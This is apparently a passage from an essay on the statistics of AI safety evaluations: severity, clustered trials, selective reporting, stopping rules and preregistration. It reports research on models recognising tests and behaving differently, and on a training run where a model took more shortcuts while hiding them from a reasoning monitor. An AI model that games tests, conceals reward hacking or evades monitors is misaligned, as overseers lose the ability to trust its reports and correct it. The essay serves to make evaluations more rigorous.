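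These scores measure what a model can do when asked. They don't show how often a model considers the question unprompted, or whether its behaviour changes when it does. Reading what models write is not a reliable way to find out. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of six open models, yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts gave no sign that the model had noticed the test. (Their grader was told to choose the lower score when in doubt, so it probably missed some signs.) Whether a given response mentioned a test was almost unrelated to the internal signal for that prompt.

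The evidence that recognition changes behaviour is mixed. Fan and colleagues gave older models a memory of either ordinary conversations or earlier test questions, then sent them harmful requests. With the ordinary memory, Mistral Large mentioned being tested in 15% of cases and responded safely in 15%. With the test memory, the figures were 97% and 92%, which looks like the model behaving well because it recognised a test. But when the instructions suggested that no test was taking place, with the test memory still in place, it mentioned a test in only 6% of cases and still responded safely in 72%. Either the memory of test questions made the model more cautious by itself, or the model still recognised the test but didn't mention it. DeepSeek-R1, given the test memory, mentioned being tested in 92% of cases but responded safely in only 7%.

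*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites two newer findings consistent with this. One is that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. The other is that recognising a test and acting on that recognition were separate abilities. Li and colleagues note that a model can also behave worse if it takes a simulation less seriously because nothing in it has real consequences. Such a test would overstate the failure rate in use.

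So a tester can't assume either that recognition has spoiled a clean result or that it hasn't. According to Heidari and colleagues, at least one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results weren't reliable.

The effect on severity depends on how recognition is spread over the trials. A system might never fail when it recognises a test and fail 1% of the time otherwise. If it recognises a random 90% of trials, its failure rate in the test is 0.1%, and 299 clean trials support "p ≤ 1%" with a severity of 0.259. The severity would be the same with a detector that catches a tenth of failures, and ten times as many trials would make up for the loss.

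The feature that reveals a test, such as an artificial setting or a standard format, is probably more often common to all the trials, so the system recognises all of them or none. If the system recognises half of all tests built in a certain way, it has at least an even chance of completing any such test without a failure, whether the test has 300 trials or 3 million. The severity of "p ≤ 1%" therefore can't rise above 0.5. Kaur makes a similar point using information theory. If a model adopts one policy for the whole test once it infers that it is being tested, all the trials together can't reveal more about its safety than that policy does.

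A positive control helps here only if it reacts to tests in the same way as the model being evaluated. A flawed model that misbehaves whether or not it recognises a test will make the procedure look more sensitive than it is against a model that behaves well when tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a more suitable control by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Anyone using this method on a new model would still need evidence that it works on models that came to act differently in tests for other reasons.

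### A training penalty that reached the reasoning

A detector that worked well last month may not work now, even if nobody has changed it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning is a good place to look for "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a monitor that reads the reasoning can be far more effective than one that sees only actions and outputs.

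In October 2026 Google described a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

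Someone who monitored only the language of the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the problem was getting worse. The 61% does not measure the fall in the number of openly discussed hacks, which may have been much smaller. Suppose there were 1,000 hacks at the start, 888 open and 112 silent, and the 26% rise in signs of hacking reflects the number of hacks. There would be about 1,260 hacks at the end, 801 open and 459 silent. Openly discussed hacks would have fallen by only about 10%, while silent ones would have roughly quadrupled. The model was apparently still discussing many of its hacks, but in fewer or different words.

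Severity depends on the share s of hacks that a careful reader of the reasoning would catch, which was 88.8% at the start of training and 63.6% at the end. If the reasoning on one trial mentions no shortcut, the claim that the model didn't take one passes with a severity of 0.888 at the start and 0.636 at the end. After 299 trials with no mention of a shortcut, the claim that the model takes shortcuts at most 1% of the time would pass with a severity of 0.93 at the start and 0.85 at the end. Finding no mention of a shortcut would still have been some evidence at the end of training, but a tester who kept using the value of s from before training would have overstated its strength.

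The true loss may be larger, because the 36.4% excludes any hack that left no sign for either method to detect. Google could count silent hacks only because it had a second way to detect them, from signs of hacking in the solutions.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. We can't tell from two small runs how large the effect would be in another model. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, nonetheless give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A developer who trains on a detector's output, even by accident, has to measure s again on the trained model before relying on a clean result from that detector.

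## Checking what was sampled

Even with a perfect detector, the severity formulas are right only if the trials are independent and come from the situations the claim is about. Both conditions depend on what the tester counts as a trial.

### What counts as one trial

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how easy it is to lose track of the unit being sampled. Kaur reports that the company tried 328 held-out prompts on the model, and four of them led to a response that counted as more harmful than a standard refusal. If each prompt is one trial, the claims that the failure rate is above 0.33% and that it is at most 3.09% each have a severity of 0.975.

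But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Users receive responses, so a claim about ordinary use needs the rate per response, and readers can only work out a range for it from the card. On one of the four prompts, the model went wrong in about half of its responses. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, between 5 and 18 responses were harmful, or 0.3% to 1.1% of the total. Dividing the four prompts by 1,640 would give 0.24%, which is too low.

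The rate per prompt instead measures how often someone who tries a prompt five times will get at least one harmful response. That may be the more relevant figure when an attacker can keep retrying.

Collecting more answers to the same questions also does not make up for having too few questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of a test score into a part that comes from which questions the tester picked and a part that comes from randomness in the answers. Repeated answers shrink only the second part. In one worked example, where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers cuts it by more than two-thirds. Miller therefore recommends averaging the answers to each question and treating the questions as the trials.

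Current disclosures are better in places. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) states that it gave Claude Haiku 5.5 61 harmful coding requests, ran each one 10 times, and got refusals 84.3% of the time. That is enough to work with. If the 610 runs were independent, the margin of error would be about ±2.9 percentage points, but if the model always responded to a given request in the same way, it would be about ±9.1. The page compares this score with those of three other Claude models, which range from 81.0% to 88.5%. Two of the three are outside the narrower margin and all are inside the wider one, so the ranking may mean little. (All four models faced the same type of test, and a comparison request by request, which Miller also recommends, could be more precise.)

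In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the results table for the main test of harmful requests, which spans 16 policy areas and seven languages, gives rates with margins but not the number of prompts. The harmless rate is 94.67% (±0.73) through the programming interface and 99.53% (±0.08) on claude.ai. If both margins were ordinary 95% margins for independent trials, they would imply about 3,600 trials through the programming interface and 28,000 on claude.ai. Anthropic may have sampled more responses on claude.ai, or the margins may allow for something other than the number of trials, but the table doesn't show which.

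### Trials that fail together

Suppose a tester makes 300 prompts from 30 templates, ten per template, by changing details such as the name of a chemical, and no prompt produces a failure. If the 300 trials are independent, the claim that the failure rate is at most 1% passes with a severity of 0.951. If the ten variants of a template always succeed or fail together, the test has only 30 independent trials. The severity then falls to 0.260, and the lowest failure-rate limit that passes with a severity of 0.95 rises from 1.0% to 9.5%.

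Most variants are probably somewhere between independent and identical. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two trials from the same cluster, here the same template. It is 0 if the variants are independent and 1 if they always have the same outcome. If the failure rate is p and one variant has failed, another variant of that template fails with probability p + ρ(1 − p). With a failure rate of 1% and a ρ of 0.1, one failure raises the chance of another from 1% to 10.9%.

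Survey statisticians have long had the same problem with people from the same household or village. Their usual correction, which Leslie Kish introduced, is the design effect. For clusters of m trials each:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Effective number of trials = n / design effect

With ten variants per template and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 300 prompts count as about 158 independent ones. The design effect corrects the variance of an average, but the severity of a clean result depends on the probability of seeing no failures. Kaur therefore treats the effective number as a rough guide and recommends a beta-binomial model.

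That model gives each template its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution whose mean is the overall rate p and whose spread depends on ρ. The variants of a template then fail independently at that template's rate. For a limit of p1 and a ρ between 0 and 1, let a = p1(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p1)(1 − ρ)/ρ. The probability that all m variants of a template succeed is:

P0 = [b(b + 1)…(b + m − 1)] / [(a + b)(a + b + 1)…(a + b + m − 1)]

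After a clean result on k templates, SEV(p ≤ p1) = 1 − P0^k. For the 300 prompts, this gives:

| ρ | Effective trials | SEV(p ≤ 1%), from effective trials | SEV(p ≤ 1%), beta-binomial | Limit at severity 0.95, beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0.951 | 0.951 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 0.795 | 0.878 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 0.422 | 0.586 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 30 | 0.260 | 0.260 | 9.5% |

The rows for 0 and 1 are the limiting cases. The shortcut is too pessimistic in the middle rows if the beta distribution is right, but that distribution may be wrong. If about 2% of templates failed half the time and the rest never failed, ρ would also be about 0.5, but the severity would be 0.45 instead of 0.586.

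A worse difficulty is that a clean result contains no information about ρ. When every trial passes, the outcomes look the same whether or not the variants are independent. The tester has to estimate ρ from something that did fail, such as an earlier model or the same model with its safeguards off, and hope that the estimate carries over. None of the nine disclosures that Kaur reviewed gave the dependence between trials.

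Clustering has often been large where people have measured it. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests of ability, with and without allowing for clusters. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the naive one, so the questions gave only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.9 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, but only 1.1 on RACE-H. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) analyses 25,028 rows of data from 500 questions and estimates the effective sample size as 812 by one method and 1,290 by another.

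A safety test that repeats its prompts in several languages probably has the same structure as MGSM, though a model's refusals might vary more between languages than its arithmetic does.

Analysts can also estimate the margin from the data, using standard errors that account for clustering, if there are enough clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring the cultural values of language models, cites a conventional minimum of about 50. With fewer clusters, such as thirty templates, the margins tend to be too narrow.

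Clustered results don't always need a correction. *GYROval* cites work by Abadie and colleagues showing that the need depends on how the sample was drawn, and not only on whether outcomes within a cluster are correlated. If a developer claims only that the system is safe on these 30 templates, the test has covered all of them and each variant can count as a trial. The correction is necessary when the developer wants to generalize from the 30 templates to thousands of others, as is nearly always the case.

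### Situations that the test left out

Suppose the test leaves out a kind of input that makes up 2% of real traffic, and the system fails on half of those inputs and no others. Its failure rate in use is 1%, but it would complete a test of any size without a failure.

A clean result limits the failure rate only for prompts like those in the test, however many trials are run. To draw any conclusion about real use, the tester must also assume something about how the test prompts relate to real traffic. One such assumption concerns coverage. If the test properly represents 98% of traffic and supports a limit of 0.1% there, the overall failure rate is at most about 2.1%, since the system might fail every time on the other 2%. A test with less than 99% coverage therefore can't support an overall limit of 1%. Another assumption concerns proportions. If no kind of prompt is more than five times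 as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most five times the rate in the test.

Either assumption needs evidence, and the available measurements aren't encouraging. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the benchmarks audited for size, with 9,089 real queries from the public collection LMSYS-Chat-1M. One measure of similarity used the words in the prompts, and the other used a neural network's representation of their meaning. By both measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries (0.18 against 0.057, and 0.19 against 0.055). By some other measures, the two benchmarks differed from each other about as much as from real use, so agreement between them doesn't show that either is representative.

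The measurements show that nobody can apply a failure rate from these benchmarks to ordinary traffic, but they don't show that the benchmarks are bad. The real queries came from ordinary users, and people who write harmful prompts for a benchmark aren't trying to imitate ordinary requests. AdvBench could be far from ordinary use and close to what attackers send. Kaur makes this point and adds that no large public collection of real attacks exists to check it against. A difference in wording also doesn't establish a difference in failure rates.

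OpenAI has more direct evidence, because it can compare its tests with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues examined "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in seven of them, no better than chance. Such prompts may still show well how a model behaves under pressure, which is why their designers chose them.

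### Testing the assumptions

Mayo and Spanos answer worries of this kind by extending severe testing to the model behind the calculation. The tester runs "misspecification tests", which check for violations of the model's assumptions, and relies on the model only if these tests would probably have found any violation that matters. Mayo grants that all statistical models are false in some respect, but she wants to know whether a model is wrong in a way that would spoil the inference.

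If the 300 prompts from 30 templates produced two failures, the tester can check whether both came from the same template. If the trials were independent, this would happen only 3% of the time, so it is good evidence of clustering. Concluding that clustering is negligible because the failures came from different templates would be the fallacy of acceptance again. With a failure rate of 1% and a ρ of 0.1, the beta-binomial model implies that two failures would come from different templates about 72% of the time, so the claim that ρ is at most 0.1 passes with a severity of only 0.28. The claim that ρ is at most 0.5 passes with a severity of 0.78. This check is impossible when there are no failures.

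The statistician Christian Hennig raises the general form of this problem in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (Gelman, Haig and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Mayo's 2018 book. Hennig agrees that tests must be severe, including misspecification tests, but doubts whether anyone has shown that misspecification tests are. Severity may be easy to calculate against a specific alternative, like the beta-binomial model above, but Hennig expects the calculation to be hard for most misspecification tests.

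A more fundamental objection is that some violations cannot be detected from the data. Tests can detect regular patterns of dependence, such as failures that bunch within templates, but not every possible pattern. Hennig gives a deliberately silly example of a process in which each observation fixes the next one to be whatever was then observed. No data could distinguish this process from independence, but if it were real, the error probabilities would be meaningless. Data alone also cannot separate dependence from differences between trials. Five failures on one template might mean that the variants affect each other or just that this template has a high failure rate.

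For failure rates, that ambiguity is often harmless, because treating each template as a single trial deals with both explanations. A condition shared by every trial is a harder problem, because the results can't reveal it. For example, a system might fail only when a certain outside service is down, and the service might have been up throughout the test. A model might also have recognised the whole test as a test.

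Hennig also points out that checking a model before using it can distort the inference that follows, because the data that pass the check are no longer typical of the model. Mayo replies that this does no harm when the check is independent of the main question. Hennig agrees, but thinks most checks aren't exactly independent of it. Mayo's reply holds for the template check. If the trials are independent with the same failure rate, then once the number of failures is known, where they fall doesn't depend on the rate. A tester can therefore look at the locations without affecting the error probabilities of the count.

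Hennig doesn't consider these objections fatal, and expects the insoluble ones to affect any rival approach too. But they limit what a tester can claim. To report a severity of 0.95, the tester has to assume there are no violations beyond those already ruled out, except ones that wouldn't change the result much.

### Drawing the sample from real use

A tester can make some assumptions true beforehand, even if they can't be checked afterwards. If the tester draws conversations at random from a large pool of real ones, each draw has the same chance of producing a failure and doesn't affect the next, even if many conversations in the pool are alike. In the earlier example, where the system fails on half of an overlooked 2% of traffic, a random sample of 299 conversations would miss that traffic only about 0.2% of the time. It would include at least one failure 95% of the time, matching the simple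 formula.

Random sampling also works on data that are already clustered. With all 25,028 rows, the results in *The Exceedance Design Effect* varied 4.4 times as much as independence would predict. With one randomly chosen row for each of the 500 questions, the discrepancy disappeared. This meant discarding 98% of the rows, but they carried far less information than the same number of independent rows would have.

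Williams and colleagues applied random sampling to a model that nobody had used yet:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the previous model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Use another model to grade the responses for each kind of misbehaviour, and treat the resulting rates as forecasts.
4. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare.

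They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. This method predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the challenging prompts. Its forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the later rates. These forecasts are useful, but not always better than those from a much simpler method. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall, because many rates hardly changed.

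The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model makes a pointless web search as if the search tool were a calculator. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the rate after release was 35.2. When Williams and colleagues separated the sources of error, they traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently, rather than to changes in what users asked. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Testers who sample prompts at random but run them in an unrealistic setting are therefore not taking a random sample of the situations that arise in real use.

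The comparison after release can't expose every error, either. The same graders produced both the forecasts and the later rates, so a failure they tend to miss would be missing from both. The pool also left out OpenAI's business accounts, developers using the programming interface, the coding product Codex, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so even accurate forecasts are evidence only about the remaining traffic.

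Outsiders don't have access to private conversations, but public ones may be a good enough substitute for some purposes. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which people had agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Across five OpenAI models, 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the rate in real use. So a tester who measures 1 failure in 10,000 on WildChat should allow for a true rate as high as perhaps 1 in 900. WildChat contains little agentic work, where the model uses tools and carries out tasks in many steps, and the errors for misbehaviour tied to that work were about 37 times larger than for the other categories.

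Some developers now publish both kinds of test. The GPT-5.5 system card has a section on representative prompts, and for GPT-5.6 OpenAI lists challenging prompts and forecasts from simulated deployment under separate headings. Publishing both seems right, since a random sample of ordinary use will contain few or no examples of a rare situation.

A tester can also combine the two by sampling a rare kind of request separately and weighting it by its share of real use. If hostile requests are 0.1% of traffic, and 1,000 clean trials support an upper limit of 0.3% on their failure rate, then failures on hostile requests add at most 0.0003 percentage points to the overall rate. This holds only if the hostile prompts in the test are a fair sample of what attackers send and the developer hasn't already used them to fix the system. Kaur gives a collection of real attack traffic higher priority than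 larger benchmarks.

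## Checking how tests were chosen, stopped and reported

A test with a good detector and a well-drawn sample can still mislead, because the tester may have chosen which of several results to publish. If a tester runs a test five times and reports only the best run, a poor system has five chances to look good. Mayo uses the term "biasing selection effect" for any way of selecting data or hypotheses that lowers a test's severity or makes the severity impossible to assess. Discarding unfavourable results lowers severity because the report is then less likely to include them, even when the claim is false. Error statisticians therefore ask what else the tester tried.

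### The dropped samples at Duke

The Duke University cancer trials, Mayo's example of "bad evidence, no test", relied on prediction models built by Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins. Bradford Perez, the student who warned about the dropped samples, worked in Potti's laboratory. His memo of spring 2008 became public in The Cancer Letter's *The Med Student's Memo* (2015). Perez had spent two weeks trying to build a model that predicts sensitivity to radiation, but failed. Someone else in the laboratory took over and built one after removing over half of the 59 samples because they didn't fit the model when checked against held-back data. That model was still unpublished, but Perez found that the laboratory had built models for chemotherapy in the same way, at times dropping almost half of the samples.

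A model that guessed at random would get roughly 30 of 59 samples right. If its developers then removed the samples it got wrong, it would have a perfect score.

In a reply that Mayo reprints in *Only those samples which fit the model best in cross validation* (2015), Potti and Nevins conceded that they sometimes used the first check to select samples and that this can make predictions look too good. They said they had usually then tested the model on independent samples. Where they had none, they thought it reasonable to proceed because the same methods had worked elsewhere. They attributed the dispute to a disagreement over "what constitutes validation".

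The Duke models had problems besides dropped samples. Independent validation samples would have made the test severe, but these had faults too. MD Anderson's *Modifications to Irreproducibility of Chemopredictors* (2007), a list of errors compiled by critics at another cancer centre, notes that only 84 of the 122 validation samples for one drug were distinct. Some samples appeared several times, labelled as responding to the drug in one place and as not responding in another.

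### One failure among twenty teams

Suppose a developer claims that a system fails at most once in 1,000 trials, and a team runs 10 trials and sees one failure. The result refutes the claim, because "p > 0.1%" passes with a severity of 0.999^10, or 0.990.

Now suppose that 20 teams each ran 10 trials of this system. Nineteen saw no failures and published nothing, so the public heard only about the other team's failure. The teams ran 200 trials between them, so the severity is 0.999^200, or 0.819. Six teams would be enough to bring it below 0.95. Even if the system met the claim, there would be up to an 18% chance that at least one of the 20 teams would see a failure. This selective reporting can happen without any team being dishonest.

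Few people would dispute this correction, because the 190 unreported trials are evidence about the same failure rate. The need for a correction is less clear if the 20 teams tested 20 unrelated systems. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, argues that a claim about one hypothesis keeps its own error rate no matter how many other hypotheses the researcher tested. If officials test 20 athletes for drugs and announce only the positive result, that result is as accurate as it would have been if they had tested only that athlete. Rubin considers it a fallacy to apply the whole group's error rate to one member.

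Mayo's answer is that a large enough search will often produce striking results by chance alone, so finding one does little to rule chance out. Both sides can agree that a team would see no failures in this system with probability 0.990 if its rate were at the limit, and that all 20 teams would see none with probability 0.819 if every system were at its limit. Someone who learns of a system only because it failed is seeing a result selected from all 20 tests, so 0.819 seems the better guide. Retesting the system that failed would make the disagreement less important, because if its rate were at the limit, it would fail again in 10 new trials only about 1% of the time.

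Searching doesn't always weaken the evidence. In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), Mayo gives the example of searching a DNA database for a match with a criminal. If the test wrongly matches an innocent person once in a billion comparisons, a search through a million innocent people will produce a false match only 0.1% of the time. Similarly, a red team that tries 10,000 prompts and reports only the one that produced working weapon instructions has refuted the claim that the system never gives them, because searching can't find a real failure in a system that cannot fail. But that single failure is little evidence about a claimed failure rate unless the team also reports the other 9,999 prompts.

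### Rerunning patched prompts

Suppose a system fails on 8 of 1,000 prompts. The developer trains it to handle those eight correctly, runs the same 1,000 prompts again and sees no failures. The formula for a clean result gives "p ≤ 0.3%" a severity of 0.950.

That figure is wrong if the claim is about new prompts. The system had already passed 992 of the prompts, and the developer had changed it specifically to pass the other eight. If the patch fixed only those eight prompts, the system would fail on about 0.8% of new ones, but the rerun would still almost certainly be clean. If the probability of a clean rerun in that case is 0.99, the severity of "p ≤ 0.3%" is 0.01.

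The rerun is good evidence for the narrower claim that the patch worked on the eight prompts and didn't break the others. It can also reveal failures that occur at random whatever the prompt, because each run gives the system a new chance to fail in that way. But a claim about the overall rate must also allow for failures tied to particular prompts, so the rerun can't test that claim more severely than it tests for those failures.

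To support a limit of 0.3%, the developer needs about 1,000 trials on new prompts with no failures. Until then, the best evidence is the original test, in which 8 failures in 1,000 trials support a limit of about 1.4% for the unpatched system. The same limit applies to the patched system if the patch made nothing worse. If the new prompts also produce failures and the developer patches those, the next test needs another set of new prompts.

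### Twelve categories at once

Suppose a developer claims that a system's failure rate is within a stated bound in each of twelve hazard categories. A reviewer tests each category at the 5% significance level and announces any significant excess. If every rate is exactly at its bound and the tests are independent, the probability of no false alarm is 0.95^12, or about 0.54, so the reviewer has about a 0.46 chance of announcing at least one excess that isn't real.

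The usual remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of tests, which gives about 0.4% for each category. With 1,000 trials per category and a bound of 0.1%, four failures would refute the claim for a category tested alone. But if all twelve rates were at the bound, at least one category would show four or more failures about 20% of the time. The chance that at least one shows five or more is about 4%, so the reviewer should require five failures to refute the claim for a category.

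No such correction is necessary when all twelve categories are clean and the developer concludes that every rate is within its bound. Suppose each category has n trials and the same bound, b. If the conclusion is false, at least one category has a rate above b. Call it category k. A single failure in any category would have spoiled the clean result, so:

P(at least one failure anywhere) ≥ P(at least one failure in category k) ≥ 1 − (1 − b)^n

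The last expression is the severity for one category tested alone, so the severity for all twelve together is at least that high. With 300 clean trials per category and a bound of 1%, that severity is at least 0.951. This holds whether or not the categories are independent.

The developer could not have drawn this conclusion if even one category had shown a failure, so multiplying the twelve severities would be a mistake. Their product, 0.55, is the probability of seeing a failure in every category if all twelve rates are 1%. Rubin makes the general point that a researcher who will draw a conclusion if any one of several tests is significant has several chances to be wrong, whereas one who requires all of them to be significant has only one.

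Requiring every category to be clean will often disqualify good systems. A system with a failure rate of 0.1% in every category, a tenth of the bound, would have less than a 3% chance of completing all 3,600 trials without a failure. A developer might then be tempted to publish only the clean categories, which brings back the problem of searching. If all twelve rates were 1% and the tests were independent, at least one category would still be clean 45% of the time.

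### Stopping rules and the likelihood principle

A tester can also get several chances at a favourable result from one test by checking the results as they arrive and stopping when they are favourable. Mayo gives figures for a researcher who tests for an effect that doesn't exist, at the 5% level, after every new observation. The chance of getting a significant result is 8.3% within two observations, 19% within ten, 37.5% within 100 and 53% within 1,000. It is 100% if there is no limit on the number of observations.

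The same thing happens with failure counts. In a test whose length is fixed in advance, one failure refutes a claimed rate of 0.1% if there are at most 51 trials, two failures refute it if there are at most 355, and so on up to five failures in at most 1,971. If the true failure rate is exactly 0.1%, a tester who watches for all five results and stops at the first will wrongly refute the claim about 14% of the time.

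Error statisticians don't object to stopping early as such. Medical researchers regularly plan interim checks in their trials and set stricter thresholds to keep the overall error rate at the intended level.

Many Bayesians think that the stopping rule is irrelevant once the data are in. They appeal to the likelihood principle. The likelihood of a failure rate is the probability of the observed data if that rate is correct. According to the principle, the likelihoods of the possible rates contain all the evidence that the data provide about the rate, and multiplying them all by the same constant doesn't change that evidence.

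For example, suppose a tester reports one failure in 40 trials, and the failure came on the last trial. The tester may have planned 40 trials, or may have planned to stop at the first failure. The likelihoods under the two plans are:

- 40 trials planned: 40 × p × (1 − p)^39
- stop at the first failure: p × (1 − p)^39

The factor of 40 appears because, with a fixed number of trials, the one failure could have come on any of the 40. This factor is the same for every value of p, so it cancels out when a Bayesian calculates the probability of each rate. Under the likelihood principle, the two plans therefore give the same evidence.

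Severity can depend on when the tester planned to stop. The claim "p > 0.1%" passes with severity 0.961 under either plan, but "p ≤ 5%" passes with severity 0.60 if the tester planned 40 trials and 0.86 if the tester planned to stop at the first failure. The results less favourable to "p ≤ 5%" are those with two or more failures under the first plan, and those with an earlier failure under the second.

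Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian statistics, thought it obvious that stopping rules don't matter. George Barnard had argued to him in 1952 that a plan to stop is only an intention in the researcher's head. It does seem odd for two testers with identical logs to draw different conclusions because their private plans for stopping differed. Ignoring stopping rules also lets researchers stop whenever they have learned enough. Richard Royall, who defends likelihoods as the measure of evidence, grants that error probabilities matter when planning a study but not when interpreting its results.

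At a 1959 meeting, the medical statistician Peter Armitage objected that someone who doesn't know about such a stopping rule will be misled. He added that Bayesians can be misled too, because a Bayesian who starts by treating all values as equally probable, and keeps sampling until the average is far enough from zero, is sure to give zero a low probability even if it is the true value. Barnard told the same meeting that he had changed his mind about cases like Armitage's. Some Bayesians reply that anyone who thinks the true value might be exactly zero should give zero a substantial probability from the start.

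Savage showed that the danger of optional stopping is limited if the researcher compares two values chosen beforehand. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance that the data will ever favour a rate of 1% by a factor of 20 or more is at most 5%, whatever the stopping rule. Mayo accepts the result but points out that it doesn't cover Armitage's example, where the alternative is any value other than zero.

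Mayo replies to the argument from intentions that a stopping rule changes how often a test misleads people, and that a tester can write the rule down for others to check. In *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025), she also rejects the idea that error statisticians must consider everything a researcher might have done. If a researcher plans 100 observations, makes 100 and gets a p-value of 0.02, the p-value is still valid, even if the researcher might have cheated after a worse result. A commenter objected that nobody can calculate a p-value without assuming what the researcher would have done with different data. That is true, but a written plan gives readers a basis for the assumption.

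The likelihood principle seems sensible in the example of the 40 trials but reckless in the example of the researcher who never gives up. Testers don't have to decide whether to accept the principle before writing a report, because people on both sides can use a report that includes all the data and the stopping rule. The principle doesn't justify hiding data, and Bayesians, like everyone else, would need the 190 clean trials from the 19 teams that didn't report.

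### Preregistration

Preregistration means publishing or depositing a time-stamped plan of a study before collecting the data. The psychologist Daniël Lakens and colleagues defend it as a way to let others judge how severe a test was, and Mayo agrees. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, accepts this for Mayo's kind of severity, but only if the researcher treats the plan as fixed. If a researcher plans three independent tests at the 5% level and reports only the significant one, readers can find the other two in the plan and lower the severity from 0.95 to 0.86.

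Rubin argues that preregistration doesn't help scientists judge severity in Popper's sense. One of Popper's measures of severity divides the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis and background knowledge by its probability given background knowledge alone. This ratio doesn't include unreported tests. Popper also required a sincere attempt at refutation, but Rubin reads him as saying that other scientists judge this by criticising the published test, without needing to know the researcher's motives or plans. Mayo had already objected that someone who picks out favourable results isn't sincerely looking for flaws.

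Rubin expects critical readers to ask about tests that seem to be missing. This may work where other scientists can run those tests themselves, but it works less well for an unreleased AI system that only its developer can test.

Rubin also argues that preregistration doesn't help with Mayo's severity if researchers may depart from the plan. Suppose a researcher plans to use one statistical test but switches to another because the data violate an assumption of the first. Over many repetitions, different samples would call for different changes, so the procedure includes an unknown number of tests and nobody can calculate its error rate. Across the five fields that Rubin surveys, about three-quarters of preregistered studies departed from their plan at least once.

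Lakens proposes that readers judge each departure by asking which other analyses were defensible and what they would have shown. Rubin replies that this ignores the analyses that other samples would have required. Mayo and Cox say no correction is needed when a researcher changes the analysis because the data fit the new one's assumptions better, rather than because it gives a more significant result. Mayo also argues that error rates should refer to the experiment actually run. Rubin answers that repetitions of that experiment would sometimes require a change of analysis too.

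Mayo's 2026 defence of preregistration doesn't mention Rubin, but it presents severity as the reason for having a plan, so a departure from it matters only if it reduces severity. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) supports treating some departures differently from others. It analyses departures that researchers make because a planned result was significant, and identifies other kinds that don't distort the inference.

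Rubin shows that the loss of severity may be unknown, but it could still be small, and testers can often put a limit on it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 planned trials crash and the other 990 are clean. Leaving out the crashes gives an upper limit of 0.30% on the failure rate, and counting them all as failures gives about 1.7%. A reader who accepts only the second limit doesn't need to know whether the tester was right to leave out the crashes. Rubin also allows that preregistration can be useful in industrial quality control, where testers understand their procedure well enough to keep it fixed. Running a fixed set of prompts through a fixed program is probably closer to quality control than to a psychology experiment.

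### What a test report must disclose

To let readers calculate severity, a report on a safety test should include:

- the planned number of trials, the stopping rule, and the number of trials actually run;
- every other test of the same claim that the developer knows of, including abandoned runs and tests by outside teams;
- every trial left out of the count, with the reason and the result if it were included;
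- which prompts the developer had already used to train or patch the system;
- the results for every category tested, and the rule for announcing an excess;
- every change to the plan, and whether the tester had seen any results before making it.

Some recent AI evaluations come close to this. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), which evaluates the long-term memory of AI agents, lists each planned analysis with any recorded departure from it, even a wrong plus or minus sign. Each plan was finalized before the relevant data existed and was not edited afterwards.

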